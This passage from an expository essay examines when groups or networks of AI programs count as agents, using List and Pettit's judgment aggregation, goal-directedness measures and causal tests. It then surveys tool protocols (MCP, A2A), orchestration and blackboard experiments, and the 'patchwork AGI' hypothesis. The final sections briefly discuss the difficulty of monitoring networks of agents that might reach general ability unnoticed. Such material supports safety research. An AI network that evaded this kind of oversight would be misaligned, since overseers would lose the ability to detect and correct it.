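He also expected the services that deal directly with people to interpret their intentions, coordinate other models and come to work as "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents". He thought they would still be easier to monitor and correct than a single agent, because their goals would be limited and spread across many parts. That advantage depends on people keeping the parts separate enough to inspect, even when merging them would be cheaper or faster.

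## When a group counts as one agent

The agency claim needs a stricter test than the rough one given at the start, which was to block one way of producing a result and see whether the system finds another. Philosophers have developed such tests for groups that we often describe as wanting things, such as companies, courts and governments. Computer scientists have developed others for software. The tests sometimes give different results, even for systems as simple as the trip script.

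### Beliefs, goals and organisation

List (2021) holds in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. His example is going to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes there is some there. The states can be very simple. A company can meet these conditions, since its accounts represent its situation, its business plan encodes its aims, and its staff act on the plan.

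To count as one agent, a group must form views and aims as a group and keep them coherent enough to act on, which is surprisingly hard. Cooperation alone is not enough. Workers on strike act together and may share an intention, but List still regards each worker, rather than the group, as the agent.

### Three consistent voters, one contradiction

Suppose three managers vote on whether to send someone to Lisbon. Let p be "the client needs an in-person meeting" and q be "one of us should fly to Lisbon".

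| | p | if p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each manager's views are consistent. Ben thinks the client needs a meeting but that a local partner could attend it, while Carla thinks a phone call would do. Yet the majority accepts p, accepts that p leads to q, and rejects q. This inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it in courts, where most judges may find that there was a valid contract, and most may find that the defendant's conduct breached it, but only a minority may find him liable.

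Replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no procedure can guarantee a complete and logically coherent set of group judgements if it accepts every combination of consistent individual views and treats all members alike and all propositions alike.

The managers' table shows why this holds for three people. If the procedure treats all people and all propositions alike, only the number of votes matters, and p, "if p then q" and "not q" have two votes each. If two votes are enough, the group accepts all three, which is a contradiction. If two votes are not enough, the group must reject all three and accept their opposites, so it holds that p is false, q is true and "if p then q" is false. This is also a contradiction, because in logic "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false.

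A group therefore has to give something up. It can let one person decide. It can require a larger majority, but with three propositions only a majority of more than two thirds guarantees consistent judgments. For three managers that means unanimity, which would leave many questions undecided. Or it can vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion, in which case the managers would send someone to Lisbon even though two of the three voted against it.

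A group's view can differ even more from its members' views. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. One thinks the danger is minor, another that the device wouldn't work, and the third that the loss of pay would be too hard to bear. Each therefore opposes the sacrifice, but a majority believes that the danger is serious, that the device would work, and that the loss of pay would be bearable. If they decide by voting on these three questions, the group commits itself to a sacrifice that every member opposes.

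This is why asking a group's members a question doesn't always reveal the group's view on it. The members' votes and the procedure together still determine the result, so nothing else is needed to explain it. But holding a view is not the same as having a goal. A script of a few lines can count votes on two premises and deduce the conclusion without being an agent.

### Why List applies this to AI

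List suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social rather than electronic hardware. He relies on functionalism, the view that agency depends on how a system's states work together, not on what the system is made of. If that is right, a brain, a computer and a company can all be agents.

He acknowledges that people make up a company, so its attitudes depend directly on theirs, whereas engineers merely cause an AI system to exist. A network of AI agents is more like a company in this respect, because the agents make up the network.

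List's other reason is practical. He thinks autonomous AI systems could leave gaps in responsibility like the one that followed the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, in which almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody was legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. This is a good reason to want an answer about agency, but it isn't evidence that any particular network is an agent.

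### Agency as predictability

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for agency that ignores a system's internal workings. Taking the intentional stance towards something means assuming it has beliefs and goals and using them to predict what it will do. In his view, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an agent. The stance works well for people and companies, but physics is more useful for predicting volcanoes. List treats such predictability only as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett thinks it is all that agency consists of.

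MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer who assumes that it moves at random gives each direction a probability of ½, which earns an average score of ln ½ ≈ −0.69. An observer who assumes that it wants the cheese but sometimes errs can do better:

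0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

The result depends heavily on which goals the researcher tests. Any system that always responds in the same way is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model against the text it outputs. A low score can also mean that nobody tested the right goal. Researchers must also be able to try out different behaviours in the system's environment, which would be difficult for a network already in use.

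Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. A mouse running through a maze might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals predict the same run. They add that with two mice, each reacting to what it expects of the other, the calculation quickly becomes intractable. This is a serious problem for measuring a large network. The ambiguity about the cheese is less serious, because an experimenter can replace the cheese with other food and see what the mouse does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) both changes the environment in controlled ways and examines the model's internal representations.

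### Agency as adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses such changes to define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it on learning that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that fits a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

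The method can also separate ends from means. In the paper's example, the mouse walks on ice and sometimes slides in the opposite direction to the one it chose. If it learns that it now slides the wrong way more often than not, it should set off away from the cheese to reach it. The experimenter then makes the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, its position was only a means to the cheese.

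The same experiment would help show whether the three travel programs, which together push people to travel more, are pursuing travel or purchases. Suppose they have data on who travels, and a new rule lets customers cancel for a full refund, so many purchases no longer lead to trips. The programs would change their methods if they were pursuing travel, but would continue as before if they were pursuing purchases.

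Awkwardly, this definition counts a thermostat as an agent only together with its design process. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on in the cold, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most systems that learn by trial and error and are then frozen. They consider this an insight, because simple agents get much of their direction from whatever created them. But the definition is less helpful for predicting what a finished system will do, since a frozen program can still pursue a target very skilfully.

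### A goal that neither part has

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends the causal approach to groups. Its simplest case is an actor–critic system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The critic's objective is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor's is to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Neither has the reward itself as its objective, but if the reward changes, the critic's predictions change and the actor's choices follow, so the pair pursues the reward.

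Kenton and colleagues had suggested that this actor–critic pair could be described either as two agents or as one. Jørgensen and colleagues justify the one-agent description. They consider a simple model with one agent legitimate if it gives the same results as the detailed model whenever someone intervenes on the parts, and they prove that the pair meets this condition. A system can therefore have a goal that none of its parts has. In this case, however, the goal did not emerge, because engineers designed the pair to pursue the reward.

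They also prove that, under certain conditions, if none of the parts that make up a decision ever changes how it responds, the whole is not an agent either. (This excludes the trivial sense in which anything "pursues" a goal that every outcome satisfies equally.) One condition is that the simple model preserves all the information on which the decision depends. The result supports the common intuition that a fixed pipeline has no goals of its own, but the guarantee no longer holds once a component starts to learn.

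A simulation shows how much the connections can matter. Five countries with 1,000 citizens between them each voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared the errors with those of a forecast that nothing would change:

| How each country decides | Change in error |
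|---|---|
| Voters pay for the costs their votes impose on others | 95% smaller |
| The median vote wins | 89% smaller |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 9% larger |

So the way a country combined its citizens' preferences affected how much it behaved like one agent. The last result is not very surprising, because a random choice is hard to predict under any theory. The simulated citizens were also perfectly rational and had simple preferences, so the experiment mainly demonstrates the method.

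### Four systems

Applied to four systems, the definitions lead to these verdicts, though they are thought experiments rather than test results:

| System | List's conditions | Intentional stance | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline that books trips | Fails: no stored goal | Passes on ordinary days | Fails without its programmer |
| Hearsay-II | Passes, in a thin sense | Passes within its task | Fails without its developers |
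| Market | Fails: no stored goal | Partly passes | Depends on the level of detail |
| Language model with ten tools | Passes | Passes | Passes, because of the model |

The pipeline is the clearest example of how a system can act predictably toward a goal without adapting when its actions stop achieving it. Because it always buys the cheapest fare, it would get the maximum score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure for the goal of a low price. But if the airline went bankrupt and payments no longer bought tickets, the script would still pay. The causal test's result is more useful to someone deciding whether to leave the system unattended.

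Hearsay-II, the blackboard system for understanding speech, comes closer. Its blackboard represents what the speaker may have said, its scheduler encodes the aim of recognising the sentence, and only the whole system has both. The intentional stance also works, since an observer who assumed the system wanted the best interpretation would expect it to start from "and Feldman" when the beginning of the sentence was unclear. But if a component began to post nonsense, the scheduler would keep using the old description of what that component should contribute until a programmer changed the description. The system meets List's conditions, but it doesn't support the agency claim because the goal belongs to the scheduler.

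The market is the hardest case. When frost destroys a coffee crop, the price rises, some people switch to tea and growers elsewhere plant more. This resembles one system that adapts to keep people supplied with drinks. A detailed causal model shows many agents, each adapting for its own reasons, but a model with a single variable for the whole market might show only one. Kenton and colleagues accept that the choice of variables can affect whether an agent appears. Jørgensen and colleagues mention markets among the groups that people might intuitively see as one agent, but List's conditions exclude them because nothing in a market encodes a goal. List's view seems better here, since supply and demand already explain the price and attributing a goal to the market would add little.

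Suppose the payment tool now only reserves a seat for a day, and its description says so. A capable language model would tell the traveller to pay by tomorrow. The model is frozen after training, like the systems Kenton and colleagues exclude, but it can still adapt within a conversation. They count people as agents partly because people adapt in this way when someone tells them that their actions have new consequences.

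### The network or the model?

By the causal test, the agent is just the model, not the whole network of eleven programs. If the developer replaces the flight search with an equivalent one, the system still tries to get the traveller to Lisbon. If she replaces the model with a script, the system stops adapting. The ten tools respond to requests in fixed ways, so, like the ice under the mouse, they are part of the route from an action to its effect.

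The traveller supplied the goal and the model pursues it, so the network as a whole is not an agent, although it contains one. List's third condition gives some reason to count the tools as part of the agent, because the model can't buy a ticket without them. But a pilot can't fly without an aeroplane either, and we don't attribute her goal to the aeroplane.

This could change if the tools learned as well. A flight search might learn which fares the model tends to choose, while the model relied on the search's ranking. Like the actor and the critic, the two might then pursue something that neither pursues alone, so evaluators would have to test them together. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) offers a framework for telling whether a group of language-model agents works as an integrated unit or as a loose collection. Integration would be useful evidence that a group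 is one agent, but a well-integrated group can still lack a goal of its own.

### Is "group agent" just shorthand?

Sceptics think all talk of group agents is a figure of speech. To them, "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" just means that its managers, directors or shareholders intend this. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account of how individuals synchronise their intentions, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research. Such an account might explain joint action without a group agent in addition to the individuals.

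List replies that economists explain firms, and political scientists explain states, by attributing goals to them, and that their best theories require this. We accept that gravity is real because physics requires it, so we have the same provisional reason to accept that group agents are real.

The sceptic's position is harder to defend in the case of the employees who voted on the safety device. The group's commitment to the pay sacrifice can't be shorthand for what its members want, because they all oppose it. The sceptic can still say that it is shorthand for their votes on the three conditions combined with the voting procedure. That longer description is usable for three people but not for a company of thousands, though this may reflect the limits of observers more than the nature of the company.

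List's argument supports treating a group as an agent only if we can't explain its behaviour well without giving it a goal. The language model with ten tools doesn't meet this condition, because the model's goal explains everything the network does. The sceptic is therefore right that "the network wants to book a flight" is shorthand. The travel programs would meet the condition if the aim of increasing travel predicted their response to a new obstacle better than their three separate targets did.

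## Language models and open protocols as connectors, 2022 to 2026

Developers of blackboard systems wrote rules for choosing the next step in each new subject, and developers of shared knowledge bases had to agree on what each term meant before two programs could exchange facts. Since 2022, developers have used language models for much of this work.

In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google described ReAct, a method that lets a model choose the next step. The model writes a little reasoning and then an action, such as a search. A short program carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This loop is not specific to any subject, whereas PROTEAN could not begin on a protein until someone had written a strategy for proteins.

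The model can also read descriptions in ordinary language, so a developer can write that a flight search's fares include taxes without first defining "fare" and "tax" in a formal language. The developers of the calendar and the flight search never need to meet to agree on what a word means, as the engineers from SRI and Stanford did with "supports".

### Toolformer, HuggingGPT and their successors

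Toolformer, which Timo Schick and others at Meta published in February 2023, was a fairly small language model that could call five tools, including a calculator, a calendar and a Wikipedia search. To train it, the team had a model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept only those whose results made the next words easier to predict. For example, in "the fare rose from €140 to €175, or 25%", a calculator's answer helps to predict "25", so the call would stay in the training data. Nobody had to label the sentences that needed a calculator. But the model learned each tool separately and could not pass one tool's result to another, so it could not have handled a multi-step task such as booking a trip.

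HuggingGPT, which researchers at Zhejiang University and Microsoft published a few weeks later, did combine tools. It used ChatGPT to coordinate specialised models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. ChatGPT divided a request into tasks, identified which tasks depended on others, and used the models' published descriptions to choose one for each task. After the models had run, it wrote the answer. In one demonstration, a user asked for a picture of a girl reading in the same pose as a boy in a photograph, and for a spoken description of the new picture. This needed separate models to find the pose, draw the girl, describe the picture and read the description aloud.

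ChatGPT, which was already a broad system, made the plan. The result therefore does not clearly show generality emerging from narrow tools, even though most of the components were narrow and no person had planned that combination.

Later systems extended the approach to far more tools. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes TaskMatrix.AI, a design for connecting language models to millions of programming interfaces, and Chain-of-Tools, which lets a model use tools that were not in its training data. Developers also began to train models on whole sequences of tool calls, rewarding the models when the task succeeded.

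### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the traveller from the earlier example wants the cheapest way to be in Lisbon by Monday. The application first asks the flight search what it offers. In the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used standard for this, the reply might include the following entry:

```
{
  "name": "search_flights",
  "description": "Finds fares in euros, taxes included.
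                  Write dates as year-month-day.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from": {"type": "string"},
      "to":   {"type": "string"},
      "date": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["from", "to", "date"]
  }
}
```

The application adds this entry to the text the model reads. The input schema specifies which fields a request must have, and software can check requests against it. Only the model uses the description, whose second sentence should prevent the earlier confusion over 03/07.

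The model then produces the name of the tool and its arguments, and the application sends them on:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_flights",
    "arguments": {"from": "London", "to": "Lisbon",
                  "date": "2027-03-07"}
  }
}
```

The flight search runs as it would for any other program and returns text, structured data or both. The application adds the result to the conversation. The model can then answer, try Saturday's flights, or check the calendar to see whether Friday's meeting could move, and the protocol does not determine which of these it does.

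Errors also go back to the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, separates faulty requests, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, from failures inside a tool. In its example of a tool failure, the tool rejects a past departure date and includes today's date in its reply. The application should pass this message to the model, which can correct the date and try again. The trip script would stop there unless its programmer had foreseen the mistake.

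The model also keeps track of the work. Under the version of MCP released in July 2026, the protocol no longer links each request to earlier ones. If a shop's server creates a basket, it returns an identifier, which the model must include when it adds an item. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the release, recommends this over hidden session data because the identifier is visible to the model, which can pass it from one tool to another. The conversation therefore holds the partial results, which was part of the blackboard's job. But the calendar receives only what the model sends it, so it cannot react to fares in the conversation as a knowledge source in Hearsay-II could react to a new syllable on the blackboard.

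### Who connects to whom

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. Like KIF, it spares developers from writing a separate connection for every pair of programs.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host is an application such as a chatbot or a code editor. Inside it, a small program called a client handles the connection to each server. A server offers one or more tools, and can also offer documents for the model to read and templates for common requests. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes this arrangement as a way to keep clear security boundaries between the parts. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download the software kits for MCP more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year.

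Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to one another. An agent's provider publishes an "agent card", a file with the agent's name, its skills in ordinary language, and instructions for connecting to it. Another agent can read the card and send that agent a task. The traveller's agent might ask an airline's agent to rebook a cancelled flight. The airline's agent could take an hour over this, ask whether an evening flight would do, and use MCP to reach the airline's seat database. The traveller's agent would need no information about that database. Each agent coordinates its own tools, but neither protocol provides a coordinator for the whole network.

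At the end of 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, hosts both MCP and A2A. It announced in June 2025 that Google had handed it A2A (Linux Foundation, 2025). In August 2026 A2A moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation's specialised body for such projects, which already held MCP. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) suggests that having both in one place could make it easier for companies to switch between AI providers. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that the Agentic AI Foundation has more than 250 members, up from fewer than 40 at its launch in December 2025, and lists Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its backers. The download figures are better evidence of MCP's success than this backing, because FIPA also had large companies behind it in the 1990s and its language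 still faded.

Agents still have difficulty finding suitable tools and other agents that they don't already know about. A server will list its tools for any client that connects, but the client must first know that the server exists. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, contrast this search with file sharing, where a computer only has to ask who has a particular file. An agent that needs help analysing data and writing a report has to find others that can understand the request, judge whether they can help, and prove who they are. Zhang and colleagues propose an extra layer of software to support this, but they have tested it only in simulations and small prototypes. They also assume that every member of the network is already a general-purpose agent when it joins.

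### An MCP call beside a KQML message

KQML, the message language of the 1990s, had a field for nearly everything in an MCP call. The table compares the earlier KQML question about the price of flight 212 with the MCP call above.

| Purpose | KQML | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of message | `ask-one` | `tools/call` |
| Sender | `:sender trip-planner` | the application's name and version, in `clientInfo` |
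| Receiver | `:receiver flight-search` | the server's web address and the tool's `name` |
| Label for matching the reply | `:reply-with q7` | `id` |
| Language of the content | `:language KIF` | always JSON, a plain-text format for data |
| Vocabulary | `:ontology air-travel` | no field |
| Content | `:content (fare flight-212 ?price)` | `arguments` |

The most important difference is that MCP has no vocabulary field. The calendar and the flight search don't need a shared ontology because the model uses their descriptions to translate between them.

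The disagreements that ontologies were meant to prevent can still happen, and they may be harder to notice. If a tool's description omits whether fares include taxes, the model will probably assume one or the other and give the traveller a believable total. A theorem prover with no definition of "tax" would have failed to find an answer.

MCP is also less explicit than KQML about what a message is for. It uses `tools/call` both to look up a fare and to buy a ticket, so only the tool being called distinguishes the two. A developer can add notes about how a tool behaves, but under the specification, applications should not trust those notes unless they trust the server. Singh objected to FIPA because outsiders cannot check what a program believes. That objection does not apply to MCP, which makes no reference to beliefs. But MCP also lacks the public commitments he wanted, so a fare in a reply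 does not oblige the airline to sell at that price.

### The same tools with different models

If the breadth of these systems came mainly from the tools, then changing the model that coordinates them should make little difference. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, a study from NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, published results that allow this check. They tested several models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. Each model answered first without tools, then with narrow tools (web search, document search and a program for running code). In a third version, the tools also included other language models, among them GPT-5. These are the percentages of correct answers:

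| Model in charge | No tools | Narrow tools | Narrow tools and other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2 | 4.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.8 | 4.6 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.2 | 14.0 | 32.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.7 | 19.8 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 | 23.4 | 35.1 | 21.2 |
| Orchestrator-8B | – | – | 37.1 |

The middle column is the closest available test of narrow tools. With the same search engine and code program, one model scored 4.6% and another scored 35.1%. GPT-5 without tools beat every other model that had them. The tools raised GPT-5's score by almost 12 points but Qwen3-8B's by only 1.5. A weak model may fail to choose useful searches or to make use of the results.

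All the models in the table are now old. None of the coordinators was a plain script, so the results don't show how much a fixed sequence of searches and calculations would have achieved.

In the last column, Qwen3-8B, a small model that can answer almost none of these questions alone, reached 30.6% once it could call other models. It relied heavily on one of them, GPT-5, which scored 35.1% on its own with narrow tools. Most of the system's breadth therefore came from a model it used as a tool, so the result doesn't show that connecting narrow parts is enough.

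Surprisingly, GPT-5 did much worse in that column, where it was in charge of other models, than with narrow tools alone, because it passed most of the work to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model. Evidently, a leading model in 2025 could be good at solving problems but poor at choosing which model should solve them.

That second skill can be trained. Su and colleagues made Orchestrator-8B by training Qwen3-8B further, rewarding correct answers, low cost and short waiting times. They also taught it to respect a user's preferences among the tools, and varied the tools and their prices from task to task so that it could not memorise one arrangement. Using the same tools, the model scored 30.6% before this training and 37.1% after it, while the average cost of a question fell from 27.6 to 9.2 US cents. This is the study's best comparison for isolating coordination, because the underlying model and the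 tools stayed the same.

Orchestrator-8B also beat GPT-5 with narrow tools, by 37.1% to 35.1%, so the combination did slightly better than its strongest member. It led by similar margins on a test of questions that require facts from several sources and on a test of customer-service tasks. However, its 80.2% on the customer-service test is below the 84.2% that OpenAI had published for GPT-5, which Su and colleagues could not reproduce. The combination cost less than a third as much as GPT-5, which is more impressive than its gain in ability.

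### The same coordinator with different tools

Su and colleagues also gave Orchestrator-8B a different set of models to call, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, none of which it had used in training. Another language model wrote a description of each new model based on its results on ten sample tasks.

| Test | Familiar models | Unfamiliar models |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.1% | 22.0% |
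| Facts from several sources | 76.3% | 73.8% |
| Customer service | 80.2% | 48.8% |

Orchestrator-8B still did better than the six other coordinators given the same unfamiliar models, so its skill carried over, and it needed only descriptions of the new models. This is fair evidence for the generality claim, because nobody had planned these combinations.

But with the coordinator unchanged, the score on Humanity's Last Exam fell by 15 points and the customer-service score by more than 30. The system's performance depended heavily on its components, and the ones that made the difference were themselves broad models. The experiment therefore supports the idea that general ability can come from a network that already includes general models, but not the older hope that narrow programs would be enough.

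### Blackboards return

Two groups revived the blackboard in 2025 with language models in place of knowledge sources. In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) used a blackboard to answer questions whose data lay somewhere in a large collection of files. They divided the files among helper agents, each of which studied its share in advance. The main agent posted requests on the blackboard without addressing them to anyone, and each helper decided whether it had something useful to contribute. They compared this system with a version in which the main agent assigned work to the helpers by name.

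The average scores over three sets of questions were as follows:

| Model used for all agents | Main agent assigns work | Helpers volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 27.6% | 31.4% |

Volunteering helped with every model, probably because a helper has better information about its own files than the main agent does. One question required a particular measure of a protein. The volunteers led the main agent to the right file and the correct answer, 60. When the main agent assigned the work, it used a similar-sounding measure from another file and got 74. In a subset of the tests, the blackboard took about as long as assigning the work but cost 1.8 times as much.

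The choice of model mattered far more than the way the agents communicated. Changing the coordination method added two to five points, while changing the model raised the blackboard's score from 7.9% to 31.4%. But Salemi and colleagues changed the model for the main agent and the helpers together, so these results don't show which of them needed to be capable.

This design is also less like a blackboard than its name suggests. The helpers post their replies to a separate board that only the main agent reads. They therefore cannot build on each other's guesses the way Hearsay-II's components could, and the main agent does all the combining.

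Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, stayed closer to the original. All their agents read a shared board and add to it. Some are experts that the system creates for each question. Others have permanent roles, such as a planner, a critic that looks for errors, and a cleaner that deletes useless messages. After each round, a separate language model reads the board and picks which agents write next, much as Corkill thought a manager should. The system averaged 81.7% on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, about one percentage point above the best rival method in the main comparison.

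Han and Zhang then removed the manager and let every agent decide for itself whether to write. Accuracy changed by about half a point or less on each of the three tests they repeated, but the agents processed between three and four and a half times as much text. Hearsay-II lost far more accuracy when its designers removed their scheduler's priorities, probably because its components could not judge whether their contributions were worth making and relied on the scheduler to do it. A language model can make that judgement, at least roughly, so a manager mostly reduces the amount of text processed. Han and Zhang's result therefore shows that a network can do without a central coordinator when each member can judge whether to contribute.

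Some researchers still hope to build broad systems from specialists. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose "societies" of small models, each trained to exceed human ability in one field, such as law or biochemistry. They argue that a society would use much less energy than one giant model and could gradually approach the breadth of general AI. But their design relies on a general-purpose model to divide each question and send the parts to the right specialists. That model could be small, as Orchestrator-8B shows, but it would have to understand questions from every field well enough to divide them.

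### What 177,436 tools are for

The experiments used a few tools that researchers had picked. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, examined the tools that developers have published for agents. Stein collected MCP servers from GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and from Smithery, a directory of such servers. A language model removed anything that was not a real server, which cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388. These servers offered 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

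The language model then sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The model also separated narrow tools, which work with one program or service, from general-purpose tools such as browser control. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with 81% of the labels for perception, reasoning and action, and with 72% of the labels for whether a tool was general-purpose.

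To estimate use, Stein counted downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the servers:

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | 13% | 3% |
| Action | 36% | 65% |
| General-purpose (of any type) | 14% | 45% |

The share of downloads that went to action tools rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and about 90% of server downloads. Most action tools supported work of medium importance, such as managing computer systems, but finance was an exception. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

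These percentages are rough. The study counts downloads, and Stein could not observe whether an agent ever called the tool. It also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a server with thirty tools weighs much more than an equally popular one with two. Tools that run on a company's own computers or are built into a chatbot often need no download, so they are missing from the count. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The trend towards action is large enough that it is probably real, but the 65% figure does not measure how agents spend their time.

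General-purpose tools account for much of the change. Their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads involved tools that can act. Microsoft's popular Playwright server, for example, lets an agent control a web browser.

An agent with a browser can use the booking page that a clinic already made for its patients, whereas the Semantic Web needed clinics to describe their appointments in a formal language. The clinic does not have to publish a tool, adopt a protocol or know that an agent has visited. The most heavily used part of this network is very different from the collection of narrow programs that earlier researchers imagined, because much of its reach comes from a broad model with a few broad tools. The 177,436 separate tools therefore matter less than one would expect from their number.

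Agents have also begun to help make the tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in the first month of work on 28% of the servers, which held 36% of the tools. Among newly published servers, the share rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and Claude was the assistant in most cases. Drexler had argued that developing new services would become a service, and this is an early, partial version of that. The evidence shows only that an AI system helped, since a settings file for a coding assistant was enough to count. A person may still have decided that the tool was needed and what it should do. But the method misses any help that left no label, and it will miss more if agents come to write tools for a single task and never publish them.

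## The patchwork hypothesis and the experiments that bear on it

In December 2025, five researchers at Google DeepMind revived the idea that general intelligence could come from connected programs, this time with language-model agents as the parts. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a general-purpose system that can do any task people routinely do. Its patchwork hypothesis is that a network of agents may reach this level before any single agent does. Most of the paper proposes safeguards for such a network, because developers mainly test and control AI systems one at a time and might not notice that a network had reached AGI.

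The patchwork hypothesis starts from the observation that AI agents have uneven skills. A model may reason at PhD level about one problem and make an embarrassing mistake on an easier one. The best models are also too expensive for most jobs, so customers will pay for cheaper, specialised agents. Protocols such as MCP and A2A make it easier to connect these agents so that they can find each other and delegate work. The network would then have a wider range of skills than any single agent, and at some point it would cover enough of what people do to count as general.

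Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A combines everything into a summary. They conclude that the group can do financial analysis although none of its members can.

But these agents differ mainly in their tools. If a developer gave agent A the search engine, the document reader and a way to run code, it might well write the report alone. The example therefore supports the hypothesis only if the group also beats one agent that has all the tools.

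Recognising a patchwork AGI would be hard, because it might not arrive at a clear moment. Tomašev and colleagues' main proposed sign is a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. The breadth is essential, since even the trip script does something its parts cannot. They also suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can manage, how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability, and whether stable, busy sub-networks form, which might act as "intelligence cores". The last sign is weak by itself, because a popular payment service would also become a stable, busy hub.

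The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a better orchestrator. People might also be part of the network. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if people did only narrow or physical jobs while the agents set the objectives. If people set the objectives, the idea becomes trivial, because a company with good software can already do most things.

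### Do the agents have different gaps?

Tomašev and colleagues cite measurements from 2025 as evidence that single agents are limited. Most models in those measurements could not complete software tasks that take people three hours. This evidence is out of date. Genewein and colleagues list among the achievements of 2026 the conversion of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. One engineer supervised Claude throughout, according to Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), so the project is not directly comparable to an unsupervised test, but three hours is clearly no longer a sensible estimate of the limit.

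AI agents' skills are still uneven in 2026, but this helps a network only if its members have different gaps. If every agent fails at a task, passing it to another will not help, and the network can do it only if the agents can combine their skills. The systems in the workplace-task study described earlier mostly shared the same weaknesses, including planning, so even a large network of them may plan badly.

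Agents do differ in what they can access. One may be allowed to read a hospital's records, while another can send payments. They also differ in their scaffolding, the instructions and software around a model. Scaffolding often improves an agent in one field but makes it worse in others. These differences are easier to remove than differences in ability, because a hospital can give another agent access and a developer can copy a set of instructions.

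### Will specialists stay cheaper?

General models are getting cheaper quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score on AI tests has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year. Tomašev and colleagues still expect specialists to remain slightly cheaper, which is plausible because the same improvements also lower the cost of running specialists.

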